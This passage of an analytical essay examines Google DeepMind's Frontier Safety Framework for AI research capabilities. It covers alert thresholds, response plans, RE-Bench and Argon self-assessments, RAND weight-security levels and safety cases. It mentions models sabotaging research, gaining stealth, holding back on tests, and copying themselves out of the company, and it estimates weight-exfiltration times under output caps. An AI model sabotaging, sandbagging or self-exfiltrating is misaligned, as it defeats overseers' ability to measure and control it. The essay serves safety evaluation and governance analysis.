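It is also unclear whether the two kinds of mitigation are enough for these levels. Google DeepMind acknowledged in version 2.0's list of future work that models at the research levels might require measures "beyond security and deployment mitigations" to ensure that safety measures and social institutions could keep adapting as AI development sped up. Securing the weights would not solve that problem if the company that owns them were itself developing AI too fast. Google was researching responses at the time, but version 3.1 still has only the two categories.

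### Moving the alert threshold

If Google finds that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL, the response plan may also include "updating the alert threshold" so that the buffer stays appropriate. Google could move the threshold either way, but after a false alarm the natural change would be to raise it. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 gave a different example for this situation, in which Google might adopt additional assessments to flag when it needed stronger mitigations.

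Raising the threshold can be right, because a laboratory will learn to ignore an alert that its models trigger for trivial reasons. But on the assumptions used above, moving the alert from 35% to 60% of the critical level also shortens the guaranteed buffer from six months to just under three, so Google would have to test twice as often. Otherwise it would need evidence that the ability grows more slowly than it had thought, or that the old test overstated how capable models were, because without such an explanation the change would just postpone the next alert.

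Repeated changes to the alert threshold are the greater danger. Each could look sensible because the model is still some way from the CCL, but together they could eliminate the margin between the threshold and the CCL. Google could guard against this by recording the original threshold, every later value and the reason for each change. The framework does not require such a record.

### The case for leaving the plan open

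Google says it keeps its plans flexible because it can't always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. A company planning for an automated researcher in 2024 might have concentrated on reviewing the code a model wrote and paid little attention to hundreds of agents working together for days. If it had bound itself to that plan, it could spend months building safeguards against the wrong problem.

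Uncertainty about timing supports the same conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, treats it as plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. It aims for an "anytime" approach, meaning that developers should be able to put mitigations in place quickly if they become necessary. It therefore favours measures that fit easily into existing ways of building models. If a laboratory has several such measures ready, it loses little by waiting to choose among them.

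That argument works well for monitoring and for many kinds of safety training, but not for measures that take a long time to build, such as new hardware protections. A sensible plan would set a start date for the slow work at the alert and leave the quick work until later. Version 3.1 allows Google to do this but doesn't require it.

Google's basic design is common among developers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies generally provide for tests of whether models are approaching dangerous capabilities, and for security and deployment mitigations when they are. frontierrisk says version 3.1 makes it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model.

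Google could nevertheless supply the missing parts without predicting the future. It sets no deadline for finishing a plan after an alert, or for putting the mitigations in place. It also specifies no minimum content, so a plan need not name a responsible person, list the work to be done or explain how Google will know the work is complete. Version 2.0 included a hold on development among the possible contents of a plan, but version 3.1 does not.

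Google could set deadlines for responding to an alert without settling any technical choices in advance. It must already have some idea of how long its buffer lasts, because it needs one to set the alert. If the buffer is six months, Google could require a plan within one month and the slowest mitigations within five, and it could shorten both periods if progress sped up.

### How an outsider could tell that a plan exists

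Google does not promise to publish a response plan or to announce that it has made one. In 2024, it was exploring policies for telling "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met an evaluation threshold. In version 3.1, the provision on disclosure to governments applies to a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so an alert alone does not trigger it.

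Google DeepMind says on its page about the framework that its safety reports contain full evaluation results and "mitigation plans", with summaries in the model cards. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro contains an example of an announced alert. In an excerpt reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, Google stated that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but not the CCL, and that Google continued to deploy mitigations in the domain.

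That statement implies that Google should have a response plan for cyber attacks, because the framework calls for one after an alert. The sentence about mitigations is weaker evidence, because it is equally consistent with a detailed plan that is on schedule and with ordinary safety work that Google would have done anyway. A list of the measures and their start dates would distinguish the two.

Google DeepMind's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers more of this, with sections on monitoring agents, safeguards against misuse and the risks of automating AI research. Descriptions of working safeguards are better evidence than a plan in one respect, because they concern things Google has done. But they can't show whether Google prepared the safeguards in advance, as a response plan is supposed to ensure, or assembled them in the last weeks before release.

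Publication can also come late. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, says that Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family and that the next would follow the general release of the 2.5 series. An alert in testing could therefore stay private for months while customers used the model and researchers worked on its successor.

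Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) notes that Google may also update its model cards, for example with new evaluations. Anyone checking whether a mitigation followed an alert therefore needs dated copies.

A model card that mentions no alert for AI research is the hardest case to interpret. The model may have been well below the threshold, or Google may have raised the threshold after an earlier alert. Readers could tell these apart only if Google published the threshold with the result and kept the old value visible when the threshold changed.

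## What Google has reported about its own models

In its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Google did not announce that any model had reached either research level or triggered an alert for one. The evidence it used changed considerably between May 2025 and October 2026. In 2025 Google relied on one benchmark of short research tasks. For Argon it also measured how much of its laboratory's code AI writes and asked senior staff about the pace of research.

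### RE-Bench and the Gemini 2.5 models

Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, in 2024. It consists of seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the model has to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the resulting model. In another, it has to build a language model without basic operations such as division and exponentiation. Google leaves out two of the tasks because they need internet access, which it doesn't allow in these tests for security reasons.

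The scoring compares each result with a good human-written solution, and a score of 1 means the model matched it. A model that scores 1 still trails human experts, who score above 1 overall.

Google's set-up for Gemini 3 Pro allows the model 32 hours per task, split into 16 attempts of two hours, and counts the best attempt. Google runs 24 attempts, repeatedly draws samples of 16 from them and takes the best of each sample, which also shows how much the score depends on luck. For one task, Google uses the average instead, because the model can't see its scores and so can't identify its best attempt.

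Counting only the best of sixteen attempts can raise a model's score a lot. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a good solution on any one attempt, it has a 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81% chance of finding at least one in sixteen. This scoring is fair for work that a program can check, such as speeding up a script, but it overstates the model's ability on work where somebody would have to read sixteen proposals to find the good one.

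In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 0.73 but also put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. The figures probably differ because the lower one describes a typical attempt and 0.73 describes the best of many. Some of the best attempts were impressive. On the task that forbids division, for example, the model used an idea from a 2021 paper on an unusual network design, which Google described as using knowledge in place of creativity.

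Google concluded that the model had not reached the automation level, then called the autonomy level. On whether it had reached the acceleration level, then called uplift, Google answered "Likely no". Google had no dedicated test for acceleration, so it reasoned that a model that performed this poorly compared with experts probably couldn't automate or greatly speed up any significant part of research.

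Google's inference holds only if a model that does poorly on long tasks also helps little with short ones. But a model can fail at every task that takes five hours and still save a researcher an hour a day by finding bugs and explaining error messages. The assumption was reasonable for a model whose typical attempt reached perhaps a fifth of expert performance, but it becomes less reasonable as scores rise.

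Google tested the 25 March 2025 version. It did not repeat the tests for the 6 May version, because the March version had stayed below the alert threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, followed in August. Google DeepMind ran the full set of tests on it because its abilities differed so much from those of earlier 2.5 models. Its RE-Bench average was 0.96, still below the alert threshold. Google described its performance as broadly similar to that of 2.5 Pro, better on some tasks and worse on others. The higher average is consistent with that description because there are only five tasks, so a rise of 0.23 in the average amounts to 1.15 points in total, which could come from just one or two tasks.

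Google also noted that the RE-Bench tasks limit how much background a model has to absorb, which makes them simpler than the full range of research work. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model can't replace a research team, but a high score would be weak evidence that it can.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of the benchmark's tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold".

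| Model | Framework version | RE-Bench result | Automation level reached? | Acceleration level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 2.0 | 0.73 | No | "Likely no" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2.0 | 0.96 | No | "Likely no" |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Better than the 2.5 models | No | No |

Google's answer changed from "Likely no" to "No", although the model was stronger and Google still had no separate test for acceleration. The change of definition in version 3.0 may explain this, since it is easier to deny that a model *has* sped up AI progress than that it *could*. But Google's stated reason was still about ability. It considered the model not yet capable of substantially accelerating progress because the model was below the warning threshold for automation.

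Google did not publish the alert threshold. Deep Think scored 0.96 without reaching it, and Gemini 3 Pro did better than the 2.5 models but was still far short. Unless Google moved the threshold between those evaluations, it was probably well above 1, so a model would have to beat the human-written solutions comfortably to trigger an alert. A high threshold is defensible because these tasks are much simpler than real research. But without a published figure, nobody outside Google could tell how many releases away the alert was.

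Google set the critical levels where it judged "in a holistic sense" that stronger precautions were needed, without trying to estimate how much harm a model would add. It described its threat models for AI research as abstract, uncertain and without historical precedent. They include economic and geopolitical upheaval if some actors automate research long before others.

Outside evaluators tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research while working on it, which a model could do without being able to speed that research up. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but unreliable at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging research during internal use, and Google's experts agreed.

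### What happened to alerts in other domains

Google has announced alerts for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which give some idea of what to expect from an alert for AI research. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, Google DeepMind said its response plan included testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the cyber test, up from 6 for the 2.5 models. Google then tried 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Building a more realistic test seems like the right response when the old one can no longer distinguish between levels of ability.

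Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in August 2025, and Google couldn't at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Later analysis persuaded Google that it had not. In November the newer Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. This was because of version 3.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind considered better calibrated to real-world harm. The new version may be better calibrated, and Google kept its mitigations in place, but the alert disappeared without the models becoming any weaker. The same could happen to an alert for AI research.

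### Argon

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Flash models. Google introduced a wider assessment of research automation with Argon, and none of these earlier models received one. But the figures in Argon's assessment cover April to September 2026, when Google's staff were working with the earlier models, so they are at least as informative about those models as about Argon.

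Google DeepMind devotes about five of the Argon report's 217 pages to this assessment, after a shorter section that compares the model with the critical levels. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model. It also found that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

According to a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi, Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological information, and the lower, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The summary doesn't list either of the AI research levels. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. So Google was reporting no significant speed-up in its research while its AI research assistant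 was getting better at avoiding detection.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the main figures behind both findings. Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now. Although senior staff are judging their own organisation, they are a sensible choice because a junior engineer may notice that code is being written faster without knowing whether the next model will arrive sooner.

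Google also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate is 30% higher, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

A result like this can mean that nothing changed or that six months is too short to tell. Suppose, with invented margins, that the standard error of the new rate is 0.02 points a month. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.08 to 0.16. It includes the old rate, so the change isn't significant, but it excludes a doubling to 0.182, so Google could fairly say that progress had not sped up that much. If the standard error is 0.04, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.20 and includes both the old rate and a doubling. The change would be "not statistically significant" in both cases, but only in the first would the index be much evidence against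 a large acceleration.

Argon lies above the trend. Google attributes this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did expect to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mathur. But we can't tell from a single model how much of its lead came from money and how much from AI.

If Argon finally speeds up Google's work, the effect will also appear too late for an assessment published at Argon's release, because it will show in Argon's successors.

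The second finding has firmer support. Agents write most of the working code and bug fixes, but a person checks every change before release. The share of pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted to a project) that staff delegate entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and the rest still need human editing. People choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training fails. Argon solves only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests, although The Indian Express reports that it scored a record 77.9% on a public benchmark of long software engineering jobs.

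When the delegated share might become a majority depends on how one extrapolates from two figures. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points a month as it did from April to September, it will pass 50% in the spring of 2030. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, doubling every seven and a half months, it will get there around the start of 2028. Two figures aren't enough to tell which projection is right, and Google could help by publishing the share every quarter.

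Zvi notes that Argon is much more aware than earlier models of being in a test, with mixed signs about whether this affects its results. A model that held back in a test of research skill would look safer than it is. Evidence from daily work has an advantage over any benchmark here, because a model would find it harder to hide its ability from hundreds of people working with it over months, particularly if they wanted the work done.

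The Argon report has a section on independent external testing for each misuse domain (weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation). Its part on research automation has no such section, so outsiders have less information about that risk than about misuse.

### What the 75% figure means

AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, according to iXBT. For several reasons, this figure doesn't show that the lab is close to either the acceleration or the automation level.

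Writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up a share *c* of a project's time and AI removes a share *a* of that coding time, the project runs 1 ÷ (1 − *ca*) times as fast. The shares in the table are invented.

| Coding's share of project time | Speed if AI removes three quarters of the coding time | Speed if AI removes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18x | 1.25x |
| 30% | 1.29x | 1.43x |
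| 50% | 1.60x | 2.00x |

Even a laboratory that spent half its time on coding would have to eliminate all of that time to double its pace. The table's figures also leave out any time spent checking and repairing AI's code. If that work takes up a third of the time saved, the 1.29x speedup falls to 1.18x.

The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much coding time it saves. Suppose programmers still write 100 lines a day, and agents add 300 lines of tests, comments and minor tools that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then writes 75% of the code without replacing any of the programmers' work. DeepMind is surely somewhere between this and full replacement, but we can't tell where from the percentage alone.

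AI writes three quarters of the code, but staff hand only about an eighth of pull requests over to it completely. In most of the rest, a person decides what to change, corrects the result or finishes it. The automation level requires a model to take over all the work of research teams, including the decisions. Based on these figures, no model at Google was close to that in September.

The 75% figure doesn't show whether a model has reached the acceleration level, because a model can speed up progress without finishing anything alone. The figure is consistent with research that has not sped up at all and with research that runs 30% faster. Google's index shows a 30% rise, but it can't confirm that research sped up by that much.

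### How far to trust the self-assessment

Google's leaders have described the same period in bolder terms. At a round table on Argon, Sergey Brin said the company was getting on track for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and cited the Flash models as evidence. Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improvement at Google DeepMind, wrote that Argon was embedded in its own evolution. In his view, the process enters a new phase when a training team asks for an allowance of Argon instead of more chips. iXBT reported both remarks alongside the finding of no significant acceleration.

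These statements are partly compatible. "Gemini helps to build Gemini" is true if Gemini fixes bugs in the training code, whatever the overall pace of research. A team that prefers Argon to additional chips presumably finds it more useful. That is some evidence about the pace of research, but the team may only be short of programmers.

A defender of the assessment could point out that Google chose to publish the faster index, Argon's place above the trend and the rising share of delegated work, all of which make its conclusion harder to defend. Google has also announced alerts in other domains when the results called for them. And executives who want to impress investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much AI contributes, so a safety report that plays down the contribution does not serve as marketing.

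A sceptic would say the alerts are a poor comparison, because Google can respond to a cyber alert by putting filters between its model and its customers, while an alert for research would lead to restrictions on Google's own researchers. The sceptic would also ask what "significant" means, since the finding gives no number for it. Zvi found the report frustrating for a similar reason. It often gave scores without a way to interpret them, and it switched between comparison models in ways that favoured Argon. He did not think Argon was dangerous enough to warrant major alarm.

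Toner and colleagues found observers split between those who expect full automation and those who expect better tools, and the same distinction matters for this evidence. A defender of Google's finding is right about automation, because people still handle too much of the work for the answer to be close, and no plausible error in a survey of twelve people would change that. A sceptic has the better case on acceleration. Google's finding may be right, but the published figures would look much the same if research had sped up by a third.

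The answer may also go out of date quickly. iXBT cites a report by Gladstone AI in which specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Such forecasts are often wrong, and "full" self-improvement may not match either of Google's levels. But if the shorter estimate is even roughly right, the next assessment should happen in less than a year.

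At the end of November, six weeks after iXBT described the findings, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further than Brin had. According to Mathur's account of Kavukcuoglu's interview with the Financial Times, he said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's models. This is hard to reconcile with the report, which attributed Argon's lead over the trend to money and chips. He may have been speaking loosely, or self-improvement may have contributed more to the three models that followed Argon. Either way, his statement is a good reason to run the index again with those models included.

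## Security levels 3 and 4 for model weights

If one of Google's models reached a research level, Google would have to show that it protects the model's weights well enough. Google recommends security level 3 for a model at the acceleration level and level 4 for one at the automation level. These security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The security condition covers further development as well as deployment, so in principle it could also delay training.

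### What a thief gains from a research model

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, as well as the work of collecting the data and developing the methods. RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, an early Google model, and a computing cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a trained model.

With most models this advantage fades as the stolen model becomes outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, compares stolen weights with stolen research know-how. Weights give a thief a model to use immediately, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The distinction is less clear for a model that can do AI research, because a thief can use it to develop new methods.

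Suppose a rival is a year behind Google, and Google trains a model that doubles the pace of its users' research. If the rival can't get the model, Google does two years' work in the next twelve months while the rival does one, and the gap grows to two years' work. If the rival steals the model at the start, the gap stays at one year or less. This matters for safety as well as for business, because a developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing, which is harder to do if it expects thieves to keep pace.

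The example assumes that the rival has enough chips for its experiments. A criminal gang probably wouldn't have enough, although it could sell the weights to someone who did. States and large companies therefore have the most to gain from stealing the weights.

### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, each intended to stop the attacker class with the same number.

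| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
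| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Level 2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied thoroughly. The company keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops, encrypts them, logs sensitive access and has outsiders test its defences. This level doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached level 2.

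At level 3, the company assumes that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires an elite outside team to attack it, and has two independent layers of security.

At level 4, the company no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It isolates the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip while a program uses it. RAND calls for four independent layers at this level because state attackers may know of many unreported software flaws.

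Even a system that meets level 4 only "likely" stops "most" operations of that class. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If five such operations targeted one laboratory and each had a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The 5% is invented, but the chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts whatever the true figure is.

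RAND's experts largely agreed about what levels 1 and 2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale summarizes expert opinion, and it is least certain at the levels that matter most for models that can accelerate or automate AI research.

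### What Google recommends, and why

For the acceleration level, Google argues that theft of the weights could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. Its version of level 3 "may include" measures to prevent anyone acting alone from accessing the weights, harden the infrastructure and keep data from leaving. Google's reason for not going further is that it expects acceleration to come from several models built into a workflow, which would make one model's weights less valuable by themselves. Version 2.0 recommended the same level without giving this reason.

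The reason is partly convincing, because a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get Google's internal tools or experimental set-up. But a rival laboratory would have its own tools, and the stolen model could help adapt them.

For the automation level, Google wants "exceptional security" even if it substantially hinders innovation. Its examples for level 4 add isolation of the weights, better data-centre security and fewer entry points for attackers. It fears that people or AI systems could make rapid progress far beyond the other critical levels.

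Google recommends only level 2+ for models that could help with weapons, partly because the people they would help most have modest resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. The actors who could do most with a stolen AI research model, by contrast, have large computing clusters, and the states among them can mount operations that level 3 is not designed to stop. Under Google's method of matching security to the likely thief, there is a good case for level 4 at the acceleration level.

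Security level 4 may also be too low for models that reach the automation level. It is meant to protect against a state's standard operations, and a model that could replace Google's research teams would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Google presents its security levels as minimums, so it could apply a higher one. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes a group working on the highest level, says that on the default path developers will probably not reach level 5 before AI research is automated.

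### The cost to innovation

RAND found that level 4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Such a limit would change daily work in a laboratory where many researchers fine-tune models and examine their internals.

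The experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave the system, and a calculation suggests why. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a token takes up 4 bytes. The agents in the earlier example, which replaced a ten-person team, wrote 200 billion tokens a year, or 0.8 terabytes. If Google capped the system's output at that rate, a thief who took over the entire channel would need two and a half years to steal the weights. If agents replaced forty such teams, the cap would have to be forty times higher, and the same theft would take 23 days. At that higher cap, a thief who used only 1% of the channel to stay hidden would need more than six years.

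Output limits can therefore work well, but they provide less protection as the model does more work. Automation may also make other restrictions less burdensome. If agents do most of the research inside the secured system, fewer people need direct access to the weights, although safety researchers would still need to study the model closely.

### Goals instead of a checklist

Google says it aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles, but not with the lists of concrete measures that RAND calls benchmarks. This is sound because RAND itself describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and security methods change quickly. Confidential computing, for example, wasn't ready for production use when RAND wrote its report in 2024. A company that followed the benchmarks item by item could miss a better method or a new threat.

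However, goals are harder to check than measures. For example, Google defines its level 2+ as RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers. If only the goals count, it is hard to tell what Google adds when it moves from 2+ to 3. The footnotes suggest that the two levels differ in the strength of their measures, but Google says only what these measures "may include".

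Google also has two aims that RAND did not set out to cover. The first is to prevent unauthorised changes to weights, whereas RAND considers only their theft, copying or mimicry. An attacker who altered a research model could influence the models it helped to build without stealing anything. The second is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for this second case and says it uses the scale because it is the most useful reference available.

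A model that does AI research does not fit neatly into RAND's classes of attacker. The insider in class 3 has valuable access but far fewer resources than an outside group. Thousands of copies of a model working on the company's training code could combine an employee's access with the labour of a large team. A company could meet RAND's definition of level 3 and still be poorly prepared for this threat.

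### When lower security counts as adequate

Google can satisfy the security condition by meeting the recommended level, or it can "otherwise assess" that the security it already applies is adequate. It gives two non-exhaustive examples of grounds for this assessment. The existing mitigations may match or exceed the security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, or Google may judge that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

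The comparison with other models makes sense if a thief could easily steal an equally good one elsewhere or download it for free, because spending heavily to protect one model would then achieve little. Google reserves the right to lower its recommendations for the same reason.

However, the comparison is with what other companies do, and they may all be doing too little. If three developers secure their research models at level 2, each can point to the other two and find level 2 adequate, and the clause would give none of them a reason to move to level 3. Google also doesn't say whether the comparison covers its own earlier models. If it does, Google could match its past practice and call that sufficient.

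The clause refers to similar capabilities *or* risk profiles, so even if no other model had capabilities similar to those of the first automated researcher, Google might be able to compare it with a less capable model that it considers about as risky. The two grounds are only examples, so Google could also give some other reason. In either case, the quality of the decision depends on Google's reasoning, which the framework doesn't promise to publish.

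### Why Google wants the whole field to move

Google further qualifies level 4 by saying that it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It argues that securing weights at one company does society little good if thieves can take a comparable model from another. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for three developers whose models are equally capable. Each developer faces a 20% chance of theft a year with weak security and a 2% chance with strong security, and the thefts are independent.

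| Developers with strong security | Chance that thieves get at least one model in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 23% |
| All three | 6% |

The first company to improve its security pays the full cost and reduces the overall risk by about 12 percentage points, while the last reduces it by 17. Each company's effort therefore reduces risk more once the others have improved. If thieves moved on to the weakest target, the first company's effort might achieve almost nothing for society.

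Competition makes the problem worse. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo concludes that market forces will not produce enough security and wants government to help.

The objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If each waits for the rest of the field to adopt level 4, nobody adopts it, and all of them can truthfully say that acting alone would have been of limited use. Google also doesn't define "the field". If it includes every capable laboratory, a single company's refusal could give all the others an excuse not to adopt level 4.

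Google came closer to making this an explicit condition in version 2.0, by saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Google improved version 3.1 by removing that sentence. It still emphasizes the field beside the recommendation for level 4, but not in the rule for accepting a model's risk. Google therefore couldn't use other companies' inaction as a direct exemption, but it could still use it indirectly, by finding that its security matches theirs and is adequate.

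The collective argument is also weakest in the case that matters most, when Google is the first to train a model at the automation level, because thieves would have no equivalent to steal elsewhere. Strong security at Google alone would cut the yearly risk in the example from 20% to 2% and keep it there until a rival caught up. That might take only months, but those months could matter a lot with a model that speeds up research. A company in that position has good reason to adopt level 4 without waiting for others.

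### How long the work takes

RAND does not say how long it takes to implement level 3 or 4. It says some of the work for level 5 may take years, and level 4 may require changes to how companies set up their data centres. If a company needs to move up several levels within a few years, RAND recommends starting the slow parts of the higher levels before the lower ones are finished.

Most later work on lead times concerns level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Nevo thought that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a national programme lasting two to three years. Level 4 shares some of the slow elements, including isolated storage and specialised hardware, but these figures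 are not estimates for level 4.

Securing software could also be slow. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites RAND's level 5 rule that software should come only from inside the company or from extremely reliable sources. It suggests that a list of all the software researchers use at a leading laboratory would be longer than the post. The level 4 rule is milder, but a company still has to approve each application individually and meet a supply-chain standard for all the software it uses.

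There is some evidence that part of the work could go faster. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that developers could build today, with proven technology, to run finished models. The facilities' restrictions, which include limited connectivity and fixed software, would suit a model that answers a narrow set of questions. They would suit automated AI research much less, because researchers and agents constantly change their software.

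If level 4 takes two years, Google can't wait for an alert before starting. Under the earlier assumptions of a four-month doubling time and an assessment every six months, an alert that guaranteed two years' notice would have to allow for thirty months of growth, because up to six months could pass before an assessment triggered it. The alert threshold would therefore be 1 ÷ 2^(30/4), or about 0.6%, of the critical level. If the critical level were a 40-hour task, the threshold would be a task of about 13 minutes.

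A better approach is to do the slow work in advance and leave the burdensome restrictions switched off until they are needed. The Institute for Security and Technology says this is the goal of its task force, which wants American laboratories to be able to activate level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. If Google could do the same for level 4, an alert at 12.5% of the critical level would give it enough time, on the same assumptions. The framework doesn't include this preparation or a date for it.

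### Google's present level and how to check it

Version 3.1 does not state which level Google's systems meet now. Google says that it tests its security infrastructure by trying to break in, improves it continually, and may commonly exceed the recommended baselines. It also bases its protection on its Secure AI Framework, which covers AI systems from data and infrastructure to applications. These descriptions do not correspond to a level on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says of laboratories in general that their current levels are not publicly stated and that some weights are still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops. Weights kept this way would fail RAND's benchmark for level 2.

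Keeping the details secret is reasonable because describing every defence would help an attacker. Publishing only the security level would reveal much less, especially if an independent auditor saw the details in private. The table lists what that auditor could ask for, based mainly on RAND's benchmarks.

| What Google would need to establish | What the auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| It protects every copy | An inventory of copies in training, research, internal use and customer services, including backups |
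| Nobody can take the weights alone | A list of people and AI agents with access, the approval rules, and logs that include refused requests |
| Authorised users can't copy the weights in bulk | The design of the access software, and the results of manual and automated attempts to extract weights |
| It can stop insiders | Tests in which the attacker starts with an employee's credentials |
| Its defences are independent | Evidence that if one layer fails the others hold: two layers at level 3, four at level 4 |
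| It has isolated the weights (level 4) | Diagrams of every connection, and a demonstration of the hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Lower security is adequate | The written judgment, its date, the models used for comparison and the name of the person responsible |

The auditor should also compare each test with the attackers it is supposed to represent. Five testers working for two weeks put in ten person-weeks, while a class 3 operation with ten people over four months would put in about 170. Withstanding the test would show that a company can resist a small, brief attack, but the auditor would need much more evidence before accepting a claim to level 3.

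## The safety case required before high-risk internal use

Google relies on deployment mitigations to address the harm a research model could do while Google's own researchers are using it, because securing the weights does not prevent that harm. At the two research levels, Google must find these mitigations good enough before it puts a model to high-risk internal use. It bases that judgment on a residual risk assessment and a safety case.

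### From safeguards to approval

For a model at a research CCL, the procedure in version 3.1 runs as follows.

1. Google builds safeguards against the capability, such as limits on what the model can access and monitors that pass suspicious behaviour on to people.
2. It tests them with automated evaluations and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The attacker here may be an outsider or the model itself.
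3. It writes a residual risk assessment. If the result is poor, it goes back to the safeguards.
4. It adds a safety case, because the model has reached a CCL.
5. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Google deploys the model and may revise the documents after incidents. Material changes to the safety case go back to the same body.

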